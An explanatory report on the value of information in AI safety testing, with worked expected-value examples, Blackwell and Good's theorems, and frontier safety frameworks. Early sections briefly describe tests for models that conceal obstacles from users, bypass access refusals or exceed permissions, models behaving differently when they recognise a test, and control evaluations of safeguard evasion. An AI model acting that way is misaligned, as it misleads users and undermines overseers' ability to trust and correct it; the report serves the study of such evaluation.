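# The value of information in AI safety evaluation, and when declining to test is rational

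## Safety tests, the decisions they serve, and ways of not testing

A safety evaluation, or safety test, gathers evidence on whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. The companies that train the most capable models run such tests during training, before release and afterwards, and some governments and independent organisations run their own. In this report, the developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its testing and release. A test takes money and staff time, and somebody has to deal with the result, so the developer has to decide beforehand when to test for a dangerous trait and whether it can ever be right not to.

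Economists and decision theorists analyze such choices using the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before. On this view, a developer should run a test when that gain outweighs the downsides of testing. The gain shrinks if the result is unlikely to change what the developer does. Testing might itself cause harm, outsiders might misuse the findings, and knowing about a danger might leave a company legally worse off. The balance can also differ for the developer and for the people the model might harm.

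### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when pushed to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe an example from cybersecurity in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. Testers give the model code that contains a security flaw, and the model completes the task by exploiting the flaw to find a hidden piece of information and submitting it.

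Even this simple design can mislead. If the same code was in the training data, the model may solve the task from memory. If the model has internet access, it may look up the flaw. Cutting off that access makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access.

Testers want to know what the model could do at its best, so they also help it perform well, which is called elicitation. They give it tools, have it reason in steps, keep the best of many attempts, or train it further on similar tasks.

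A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceive or exceed its instructions. In one such test from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, an obstacle prevents the model from finishing a task, and the testers check whether the model conceals or misrepresents the obstacle to the user. Other tests in the same set check whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, bypass explicit refusals of access or exceed their permissions.

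A model can be capable of a behavior without tending toward it. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes a model's capability to tell the truth from its propensity to do so consistently when lying would bring some advantage. Test scores easily mix the two, because a model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may be more honest or may only know more.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more capability always helps with a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Their example is risk aversion, where both the reckless and the overcautious choose badly. In their experiments on six families of models, measures of capability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The distinction matters for safety because a dangerous capability is mainly a problem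 when a malicious person, or a model with bad tendencies, uses it, while a tendency to deceive does damage even when every user means well.

Grey and Segerie add control evaluations, which test whether safeguards still hold when a model actively tries to get round them.

A capability test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a prompt or tool the testers didn't try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Propensity tests have a further difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is for, respected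 warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

### What a result can change

Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to name the decision a test will serve before they build it, since the decision determines what is worth measuring. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and worries that it would help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with insiders, people already employed at the sites. The test should therefore measure whether the system can write code that moves from machine to machine inside a network without standard security products detecting it. It need not measure general programming skill, which the insiders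 already have, or the ability to scout a target from outside. They also want the experts to agree on the danger threshold at the design stage, so that nobody argues about it after seeing the results.

A result can inform at least seven decisions:

- Release the model as it stands, if the tests find nothing above the developer's thresholds.
- Release it with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records a finding of this type: the company concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards.
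- Restrict access, for instance by opening the riskiest functions only to vetted users.
- Retrain the model to remove a bad tendency. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour during training and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify the run.
- Strengthen security, so that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model itself cannot reach systems it should not. Preliminary evidence about Astra's abilities was one of the reasons for tighter containment during training in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
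- Pause training, or hold the model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists both among the company's measures and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.
- Warn others. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the case of a company or country that discovers that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, and that may find it in its own interest to tell the rest so that they can prepare.

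These decisions come up more than once. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages (research, internal use by employees and external release) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. A test result obtained just before release comes too late to inform decisions about how to contain the model during training.

A safety test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release, while one that is too strict keeps a useful model from people who would have benefited. Gekker and colleagues note that overly strict tests can also do harm more slowly, because people may stop trusting them and then ignore them when the danger is real.

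### Frameworks, system cards and outside testers

Many developers commit in advance to some link between test results and decisions. They do this in frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out which capabilities would worry the developer, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what these documents share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing and an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate the model's capabilities.

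Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example of such a link. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, Anthropic plans filters, access controls, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, and security measures. The policy separates these plans from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which the company does not commit to following alone. Frameworks also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry.

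A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. Readers can compare the card with the framework to see whether the developer did what it committed to do. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers its publicly released models together, as well as some models it uses only internally, and explains whether Anthropic thinks their benefits justify their risks.

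Most testing still takes place inside the companies, as the journalist Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The exceptions are government bodies and independent evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tests both before and after release, and argues that a state tester brings independence and knowledge of national security that a company lacks. The institute did not think the science was mature enough to certify a model as safe. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, they may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

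### What the developer believes beforehand

Before seeing a test result, every developer has some estimate of how likely the model is to have the trait in question. This estimate is its prior probability. For dangerous hacking skill, the prior is low if last year's model failed nearly every task in a hacking test and the new one is only slightly larger, but high if last year's model narrowly missed the threshold. The test result then raises or lowers the probability, and a good test changes it more than a poor one.

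The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, while holding it back brings neither gain nor loss. If the developer puts the chance of danger at one in twenty, the expected value of release is 95 minus 50, or 45, so release is better. At one in ten, it is 90 minus 100, or −10, so holding back is better. A test is useful for this decision if it can shift the developer's estimate of the danger enough to change which choice is better.

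The result depends as much on whose gains and losses are counted as on the probabilities. If most of the loss of 1,000 would fall on outsiders who could never recover it from the developer, release can have a positive expected value for the developer but a negative one for everyone combined.

### Five ways of not testing

Critics and companies alike speak of a developer that "did not test" a model, and the phrase covers at least five different practices.

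*Not testing at all* means the developer runs no procedure that could produce evidence on the question and decides on its prior alone. A company that releases a coding model without checking whether the model can find security flaws has not tested for that ability, however many other tests it has run.

*Testing weakly* means running a test that would probably come out clean whether or not the model had the trait. For example, a tester might ask once, in plain words, for a program that attacks a bank, receive a refusal, and record that the model cannot write one. The refusal shows only that the model declined that request. Kumari describes an example from Anthropic's research in which a user passes off a romance scam, step by step, as help for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless on its own, so a test that uses single questions would miss the scam.

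A test can be weak without being dishonest. In an October 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, but judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Some testers use weak tests deliberately, as a first step. The AI Security Institute starts with automated tests that take a few days and in which it places little confidence. If these turn up something worrying, it moves on to more intensive tests that last up to several weeks. The institute says it is an open question whether the quick tests miss dangerous models.

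*Testing without recording* means running a test and seeing the result but keeping no log, score or memo of it. For example, an engineer spends an afternoon testing whether a customer-service model will lie about refunds, finds that it will, and mentions this to a colleague but saves nothing. Two people at the company now know, but whoever decides on the release may not be one of them, and nobody can check or repeat the work later.

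*Testing without publishing* means that the developer keeps the result private but can still act on it. A company might find that its model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus, add filters, and leave both the method and the finding out of the system card. Developers often withhold only part of the information. Anthropic allows itself to redact passages of its Risk Reports for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety, and commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research works inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

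*Assuming the worst* means that the developer skips the test and acts as if it had come back positive. For example, it might treat a new model as able to help with biological weapons, put the matching filters and security in place, and avoid weeks of work with outside experts. A developer that claims to assume the worst but releases the model without the safeguards a positive result would require has only skipped the test.

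Some cases fall in between. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but found it increasingly hard to be confident of this. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not depend on that judgement alone.

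Deliberate ignorance is choosing not to obtain information that one could obtain with little or no effort or expense, and only some of these practices qualify. Not testing at all qualifies if the developer had an easy, workable test available and chose not to run it, but not if the only sound test would take months or nobody has devised one yet. A weak test qualifies if the developer knew an easy way to strengthen it and chose not to. A company that tests but does not publish is keeping a secret rather than staying ignorant, because it knows the result. When nobody records the result, the tester still knows it, so the term fits only managers who arranged not to be told. Assuming the worst can technically meet the definition if the test would have been easy, though the developer is then already taking the precautions a bad result would require.

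## How the value of a test is defined and calculated

The method for calculating the value of a test comes from research on business decisions. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) showed how a manager facing an uncertain choice can work out whether to pay for more evidence first. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) brought the idea to engineers and described perfect information as something a clairvoyant might sell. Health economists now use the method to judge whether a health system should wait for another trial before paying for a treatment.

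A developer has to decide whether to run a test before knowing the result, so it works out which action would be best for each possible result and how much that action would be worth. To get the value of the test, it averages these amounts, weighted by the probability of each result, and subtracts the value of the best action without the test.

### The formulas

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of learning the truth for certain. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, give a general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

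EVPI = E[ max_d U(d, θ) ] − max_d E[ U(d, θ) ]

The letter d stands for a decision, such as releasing a model or holding it back, and θ (theta) stands for the unknown truth, such as whether the model is dangerous. U(d, θ) is the payoff from decision d when the truth is θ. E means the average over the possible truths, weighted by their prior probabilities, and max_d means the highest value that any available decision gives.

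The two terms of the formula differ only in when the decision is made. In the left term, the decision-maker learns the truth and then picks the best decision for it, while in the right term they must pick one decision for all the possible truths and accept its average result.

Real tests make mistakes. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a particular imperfect test, before its cost:

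EVSI = E_X[ max_d E[ U(d, θ) | X ] ] − max_d E[ U(d, θ) ]

X is the test result, and the vertical bar means "given", so the inner average uses the decision-maker's probabilities after seeing X. E_X averages over the possible results.

Both values are in the same units as the payoffs, which need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest the number of patients cured as an alternative. Both formulas assume that the decision-maker cares only about the average payoff, so someone who would accept a lower average to avoid a small chance of disaster has to adjust the payoffs to reflect that preference before using them. Neither value can be negative if the decision-maker is free to ignore the result, which is the idea behind Good's theorem.

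### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. The numbers in this example are invented. The developer can release the model without restrictions, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. Safeguards lower the benefit of a safe model by blocking some legitimate uses, but they prevent most of the harm from a dangerous one. The payoffs below are for society as a whole, and the developer's own payoffs could be quite different.

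| Decision | Payoff if the model is safe | Payoff if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 100 | −2,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 70 | −100 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 |

Without a test, the expected values are:

- Unrestricted release: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−2,000) = 90 − 200 = −110
- Release with safeguards: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × (−100) = 63 − 10 = 53
- Holding back: 0

Release with safeguards is best, at 53.

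With perfect information, the developer would release a safe model without restrictions and hold back a dangerous one. The expected value would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, so EVPI is 90 − 53 = 37. No test of whether this model is dangerous can be worth more than 37.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also calculate EVPI from opportunity losses, which measure how far the chosen action falls short of the best one for each possible truth. If the model is safe, release with safeguards is 30 worse for society than unrestricted release. If it is dangerous, release with safeguards is 100 worse than holding it back. Weighting these losses by their probabilities gives an EVPI of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 27 + 10 = 37. Nearly three-quarters of the EVPI in this example comes from restricting a model that is safe.

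Safeguards are the right choice here for someone who doesn't know the truth, even though no one who knew it would choose them. The chance of making a mistake is therefore a poor measure of what information is worth. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example with three treatments. The treatment that looks best on current evidence has a 60% chance of being the wrong choice, but its expected benefit is 13 units of health, and perfect information would add only 2.

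Now suppose the developer can run a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and specificity is the share of safe models that it clears. After a flag, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of danger:

P(dangerous | flag) = P(flag | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(flag)

The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so P(flag) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. The probability of danger after a flag is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 47%. Safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones, so among 1,000 models the test would flag 90 of the 900 safe ones and only 80 of the 100 dangerous ones.

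A pass has a probability of 0.83. The test misses 20% of dangerous models, so the probability of danger after a pass is (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 0.83, or about 2.4%.

The developer then compares its three options again for each result. The table also shows a better test, with a sensitivity of 98% and the same specificity.

| | Flag, 80% test | Pass, 80% test | Flag, 98% test | Pass, 98% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
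| Probability of this result | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.188 | 0.812 |
| Probability of danger after it | 47% | 2.4% | 52% | 0.25% |
| Value of unrestricted release | −888 | 49.4 | −995 | 94.8 |
| Value of release with safeguards | −10 | 65.9 | −18.6 | 69.6 |
| Value of holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best decision | Hold back | Safeguards | Hold back | Unrestricted release |

With the 80% test, the developer holds the model back after a flag and releases it with safeguards after a pass. The expected value is 0.17 × 0 + 0.83 × 65.9 = 54.7, so the test is worth 54.7 − 53 = 1.7. The value is small because the loss from holding back safe models offsets most of the gain from holding back dangerous ones. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 80 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones. Holding back all 170 avoids 8,000 in harm but gives up 6,300 in benefits.

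With the 98% test, the developer can release without restrictions after a pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after a pass is (0.02 × 0.1) ÷ 0.812, or about one in 400. The expected value is 0.188 × 0 + 0.812 × 94.8 = 77, so the test is worth 77 − 53 = 24.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to value

The jump from 1.7 to 24 follows from the probabilities at which the best decision changes. With these payoffs, unrestricted release is best when the probability of danger is below about 1.6%, holding back is best above about 41%, and safeguards are best in between. A pass on the 80% test lowers the probability from 10% to 2.4%, which is still too high for unrestricted release, so the developer uses safeguards, as it would have without the test. Raiffa and Schlaifer assign a value of zero to any result that leaves the choice unchanged.

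If specificity stays at 90%, the value of the test rises with sensitivity as follows:

| Sensitivity | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the test | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 8 | 18 | 24 | 28 |

At a sensitivity of 60%, neither result changes the decision, so the test has no value. The value rises slowly until sensitivity reaches about 87%. Above that point, a pass justifies unrestricted release, and the value rises steeply. Even at 100% sensitivity, the value is below 37 because the developer still holds back one safe model in ten.

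The share of correct verdicts is an even worse guide to a test's value. The 80% test gives the correct verdict on 89% of models and the 98% test on 90.8%, yet the 98% test has fourteen times the value. A procedure that passed every model without testing any would be right 90% of the time but would have no value.

In 1984, Radner and Stiglitz showed in a fairly general model that a very small amount of information has no marginal value. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that if a larger amount is useful, returns must increase over some range. The intuition, which Whitmeyer (2024) gives in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, is that when the prior lies well inside the range where one action is best, evidence that barely moves it cannot change the choice.

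This does not hold for all weak tests, however. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and assumes that the decision-maker picks the most useful test that provides a given amount. Under those conditions, even a little information has some value, and returns never increase. In the release example, a test that catches only 5% of dangerous models but never flags a safe one is worth 0.5, because each flag is conclusive and prevents a loss of 100. The test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches twelve times as many dangerous models but is worth nothing. A developer with a small budget may therefore do better to look for rare but decisive evidence than to run a weak version of a broad test.

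The value of a test also depends on what the developer is able and willing to do. The next table removes one option at a time.

| Options available | Best value without a test | EVPI | Value of the 80% test | Value of the 98% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 53 | 37 | 1.7 | 24 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 90 | 41 | 77 |
| No holding back | 53 | 27 | 0 | 20.5 |
| No unrestricted release | 53 | 10 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

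Without safeguards, the 80% test is worth 41, because the developer must either release the model at enormous risk or not release it. Safeguards that work can therefore partly replace testing. A developer that would never hold a model back gains nothing from the 80% test. For a developer that would never release a model without restrictions, improving the test to 98% adds less than 2.

Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledge that the list of options comes from the decision-maker's intuition, before any formal analysis begins. A developer that overlooks a workable option, such as retraining the model, can therefore get the wrong value for a test even if its arithmetic is correct.

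### When one test is better for everyone

All these values depend on one prior and one set of payoffs, which people may dispute. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, looked for conditions under which one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs. By Blackwell's theorem, test A is at least as good as test B in every decision problem if and only if B amounts to A with noise added. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) calls adding this noise "garbling".

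For example, anyone with the 98% test can turn it into the 80% test by randomly changing about 18% of its flags to passes and about 2% of its passes to flags. The results then catch 80% of dangerous models and clear 90% of safe ones. Someone with the 98% test can therefore copy whatever a user of the 80% test would do, so having the 98% test instead can never leave them worse off.

Blackwell's 1951 paper proved the full equivalence only for cases with two possible truths, such as safe and dangerous. Others extended it, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed the remaining restriction on the number of outcomes an experiment may have. According to *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025), when there are two possible truths, a ranking based only on choices between two actions, such as release or hold, is enough to give Blackwell's ranking for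 all decisions.

Under the rule in Blackwell's 1951 paper for pass-or-fail tests of a yes-or-no question, a flag from the better test must raise the probability of danger at least as much as a flag from the other test, and a pass must lower it at least as much. In many pairs, neither test meets this condition. For example, a pass on a strict test with 98% sensitivity and 70% specificity lowers the probability of danger more than a pass on a lenient test with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, but a flag from the lenient test raises it more.

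Which test is better depends on the options the developer has. With all three options available, the strict test is worth 15.1 in the release example and the lenient test 7.4. If unrestricted release is not an option, the strict test is worth nothing, because a flag raises the probability of danger only to about 27% and the developer uses safeguards whether or not the test flags the model. The lenient test is still worth 7.4.

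Such conflicts are common because testers can usually raise a test's sensitivity by lowering its specificity. If a test gives a score, lowering the score that triggers a flag will flag more dangerous models but also more safe ones. If two versions of a test differ only in their cut-offs, usually neither will be better for everyone.

The ranking is even more fragile when danger comes in degrees. Suppose one test never flags harmless models, flags half of the moderately dangerous ones and flags all of the very dangerous ones. A second test flags 40%, 50% and 60% of these groups. The first test is better for every decision-maker, by a result in Blackwell's 1951 paper, but only because the second test's middle rate is exactly halfway between its other two. If the second test flagged 61% of the very dangerous models instead of 60%, Blackwell's ordering would no longer rank the two tests, and some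 unusual decision-maker would prefer the second.

A narrower comparison avoids this oddity. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an ordering by the statistician Lehmann that covers only decisions where higher states call for higher actions. Most release decisions have this form, since more dangerous models call for more caution. Lehmann's ordering still ranks the stronger test above its rival after the change to 61%. But it does not rank the strict and lenient tests against each other, so a developer choosing between them still has to specify its options and payoffs.

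### Net value after cost and delay

Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the expected cost of a test from its EVSI to get the expected net gain of sampling. Health economists call this difference the expected net benefit of sampling. If a test costs the equivalent of 3 in the release example, the 98% test has a net value of 21 and the 80% test has a net value of −1.3.

EVPI is useful for ruling tests out early, because it is usually easier to compute than EVSI and needs no assumptions about how the test performs. In their medical example, Fenwick and colleagues multiply EVPI by the number of patients the decision would affect over five years and get about $47 million. Research that costs more than that cannot be worthwhile. Research that costs less may be, but the analyst has to calculate the EVSI of a specific study to find out.

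A negative net value rules out a test only if the test serves no other purpose. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which applies these formulas to companies' trials of AI systems, recommends against a pilot whose EVSI is below its cost unless someone gives an independent reason to run it. In one of its examples, a shadow run can reveal a system's errors but not how much value the system would add. The run's EVSI is therefore zero for the question of value, but a company might still fund it to learn about risks.

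Delay can matter more than the cost of the test. Suppose the model in the release example has a useful life of twelve months, with gains and losses spread evenly over that period, and the developer holds the model back during testing. A month of testing then removes one-twelfth of the value of whatever follows. With the 98% test, the expected value falls from 77 to 70.6, still well above the 53 from releasing immediately with safeguards. With the 80% test, it falls from 54.7 to 50.1, so the developer would do better to skip the test, even if it were free. The 80% test stops being worthwhile after about 11 days of delay, and the 98% test after nearly four months.

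A faster test can therefore be better than a more accurate one. If the 98% test took four months, a two-week test with 90% sensitivity would be the better choice. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* compares toxicity tests for chemicals in the same way, counting how long each test takes as well as its cost and the uncertainty it removes.

Delay harms patients in drug regulation too, but the benefit of better evidence can outweigh that harm. In an illustration from *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (2025), a two-year study improves a decision that affects 5,000 later patients. Those patients gain 435.5 years of good health in total, while other patients lose 127.4 years because of the delay, which leaves a net gain of 308.1 years.

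The developer may also be able to release the model with safeguards while testing it. The expected gain from a one-month 98% test then rises from 17.6 to 22, because society benefits from the restricted model during that month. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* similarly gives a formula for clinical trials that counts the benefits to patients during a trial as well as after it.

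Testing after release works well only if the developer can reverse the release. Health economists distinguish "approval with research", where patients get a treatment while the study continues, from "only in research", where approval waits. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* notes that when reversing an approval is costly, new evidence is worth less after approval than before it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it cannot undo harm already done. It cannot recall weights it has published, so a later test can at most help it warn others and prepare defences.

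## The theorem that free information never hurts, and where it fails

In the release example, the value of a test before subtracting its cost was sometimes zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in general in 1967. By his theorem, deciding after seeing free evidence has at least as high an expected value as deciding before, and a higher one if some possible result would change the best action. To justify turning down a free and relevant test, a developer therefore has to show that one of the theorem's premises fails in its case.

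### The proof

For any action j and possible test result k, let g(k, j) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected payoff of j given k. For each action j, the sum of g(k, j) over all results is the action's expected value without the test.

A developer that decides now has to choose one action for all the results, so the best it can expect is max_j Σ_k g(k, j). A developer that waits can choose a separate action for each result, so it can expect Σ_k max_j g(k, j). Whichever single action is best overall, the best action for a particular result does at least as well when that result comes up. Adding up over the results gives the theorem:

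Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

In words, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. For the 80% test in the release example, the products are:

| Action | Flag | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | −151 | 41 | −110 |
| Release with safeguards | −1.7 | 54.7 | 53 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the developer has to pick one row, and the best total is 53. With the test, it can pick the best entry in each column, which gives 0 + 54.7 = 54.7.

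L. J. Savage, whose decision theory Good used, had already given the shorter argument that the decision-maker is "free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

A dangerous model may still pass a test, and the developer may then do worse than if it had never run the test. As Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don’t Look Now*, the theorem concerns only what the decision-maker can expect beforehand.

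### Ramsey, Hosiasson and Good

Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. In 1957 Ayer considered a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many further facts about the race. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the probability that uses more evidence if each correctly describes how far its own evidence supports a win. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well.

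Others had reached this answer decades earlier. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a proof that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Ramsey plotted the value of the best available action against the probability of some unknown proposition and showed that the curve bends upwards. Evidence moves the probability up or down, and on such a curve the average of the values at the two new points is higher than the value at the starting point.

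Ramsey never published the note. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published an argument in 1931, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that later writers on the theorem overlooked it. Hosiasson imagined a bettor who repeatedly chooses among gambles on an event, and she compared having more information about each occasion with having less. If the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, the bettor's actual winnings over the series are at least as large with more information. Without that assumption, the bettor's total expected winnings are still at least as large.

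### The premises

The theorem depends on seven premises:

- Looking costs nothing.
- Looking changes neither the facts nor the payoff of any action.
- The decision-maker is certain to update correctly on the evidence and then choose the best action.
- The evidence is exact, so that the decision-maker learns which one of several mutually exclusive results is true.
- The decision-maker has a single, precise probability for each possibility.
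- The decision-maker maximises expected utility, with no extra aversion to risk.
- Nobody else behaves differently because the decision-maker is informed.

### Costs and side effects

Good limited the theorem to evidence that takes negligible money and time to get, so an expensive or slow test is no counterexample. Skyrms imagines a harder case, in which someone can always get another piece of free information and can always postpone the decision. Accepting each offer looks right on its own, but a person who accepts them all never acts. The theorem compares deciding now with deciding after a particular experiment, so it doesn't support a policy of always running one more test.

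Examining something can also ruin it. Skyrms borrows an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it to check. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first read a free summary of the novel's plot. The reader would enjoy the novel more than the biography, but only without knowing who the villain is, so reading the summary leaves the reader with worse options.

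A defender of the theorem can reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different action from reading an unspoiled one, so the reader no longer has the same options. This reply preserves it, but anyone applying the theorem must then check that getting the information leaves every option as good as it was. For example, a developer that retrains a model on a test's findings has changed what the test measured.

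Philosophers have also devised cases in which looking doesn't change the facts but is evidence about them. In one of Schwarz's cases, a person must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted the person would look, or $2 in the white box if she predicted they would not. The person initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Without looking, they take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. After looking, they become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by their original probabilities.

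Skyrms argued that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates, but holds in causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects. Schwarz's case counts against the claim about causal decision theory, since the person in it follows that theory. The weather is irrelevant to the boxes, but the person also learns that they looked.

### Distrust of one's later self

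The proof requires decision-makers to be certain that they will respond correctly to the evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody should be certain of this, because people make well-known errors of reasoning. Even someone who has always reasoned correctly may have grounds to think that they might not next time.

In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she does not know. She can decline, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Without more information, no bet is worth more to her than declining, but she can look at the first toss before deciding. If it lands heads, the correct probability of heads on the second toss is two-thirds, and the small bet on heads is worth a third of a dollar. If it lands tails, the small bet on tails is worth the same amount.

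But if Ann overreacts and becomes more than 90% confident, the large bet will look best to her, even though by the correct probability it loses $2 on average. (Neth uses exactly 90%, at which the two bets tie.) If the chance that she overreacts is ε, seeing the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars. This is negative when ε is above 1/7, in which case Ann should refuse to look.

Neth suggests that the same worry explains some ordinary habits. A teacher who grades without seeing names avoids giving too much weight to a student's earlier marks. An investor who doesn't check share prices every day avoids reacting to small movements.

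The later self may also reason perfectly but want something else. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person who repeatedly decides how much to consume of something whose effect on their future welfare is uncertain. Because the person has inconsistent preferences over time and cannot commit to a plan, they may stop learning about the effect even though learning is free. A former smoker who believes that smoking is very dangerous, for example, might avoid learning the exact risk in case it is low enough to tempt a later self to start again. In the model, every outcome with this kind of ignorance is better for all the person's successive selves than the outcome with complete learning.

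A defender of the theorem can treat these as failures of rationality or self-control, which the theorem was never meant to cover. But that defence is not available when one person gathers the evidence and another acts on it. As Neth notes, Good recognised in 1974 that his argument does not apply to whether someone else should learn more before deciding. In an AI company, staff often run the tests while managers decide on the release.

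### Inexact evidence

Ahmed and Salow's counterexample uses a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand can point in any of 60 directions, which we can number from 0 to 59, and a person who glances at it can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the person concludes that the number is probably even, when it is in fact odd. If the hand points at an even number, the glance makes odd look more likely.

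Suppose the person can buy a bet on odd or a bet on even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, they value each bet at 50 cents, so they buy neither. After looking, they value the losing bet at about 67 cents, so they buy it and lose 60 cents every time. Anyone who knows this in advance should refuse to look.

The proof fails here because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. A pass excludes a flag, but "between 51 and 53" and "between 52 and 54" can both be true. One objection is that a person left with 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand must point at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that the person could do this only if they knew exactly which evidence they had received, which people with limited eyesight may not. Another objection is that a glance should make the true position seem more likely than its neighbours. If it gives the true position a probability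 of 80% and each neighbour 10%, looking is worthwhile. But whenever each neighbour gets more than 25%, the problem remains at a suitable price for the bets.

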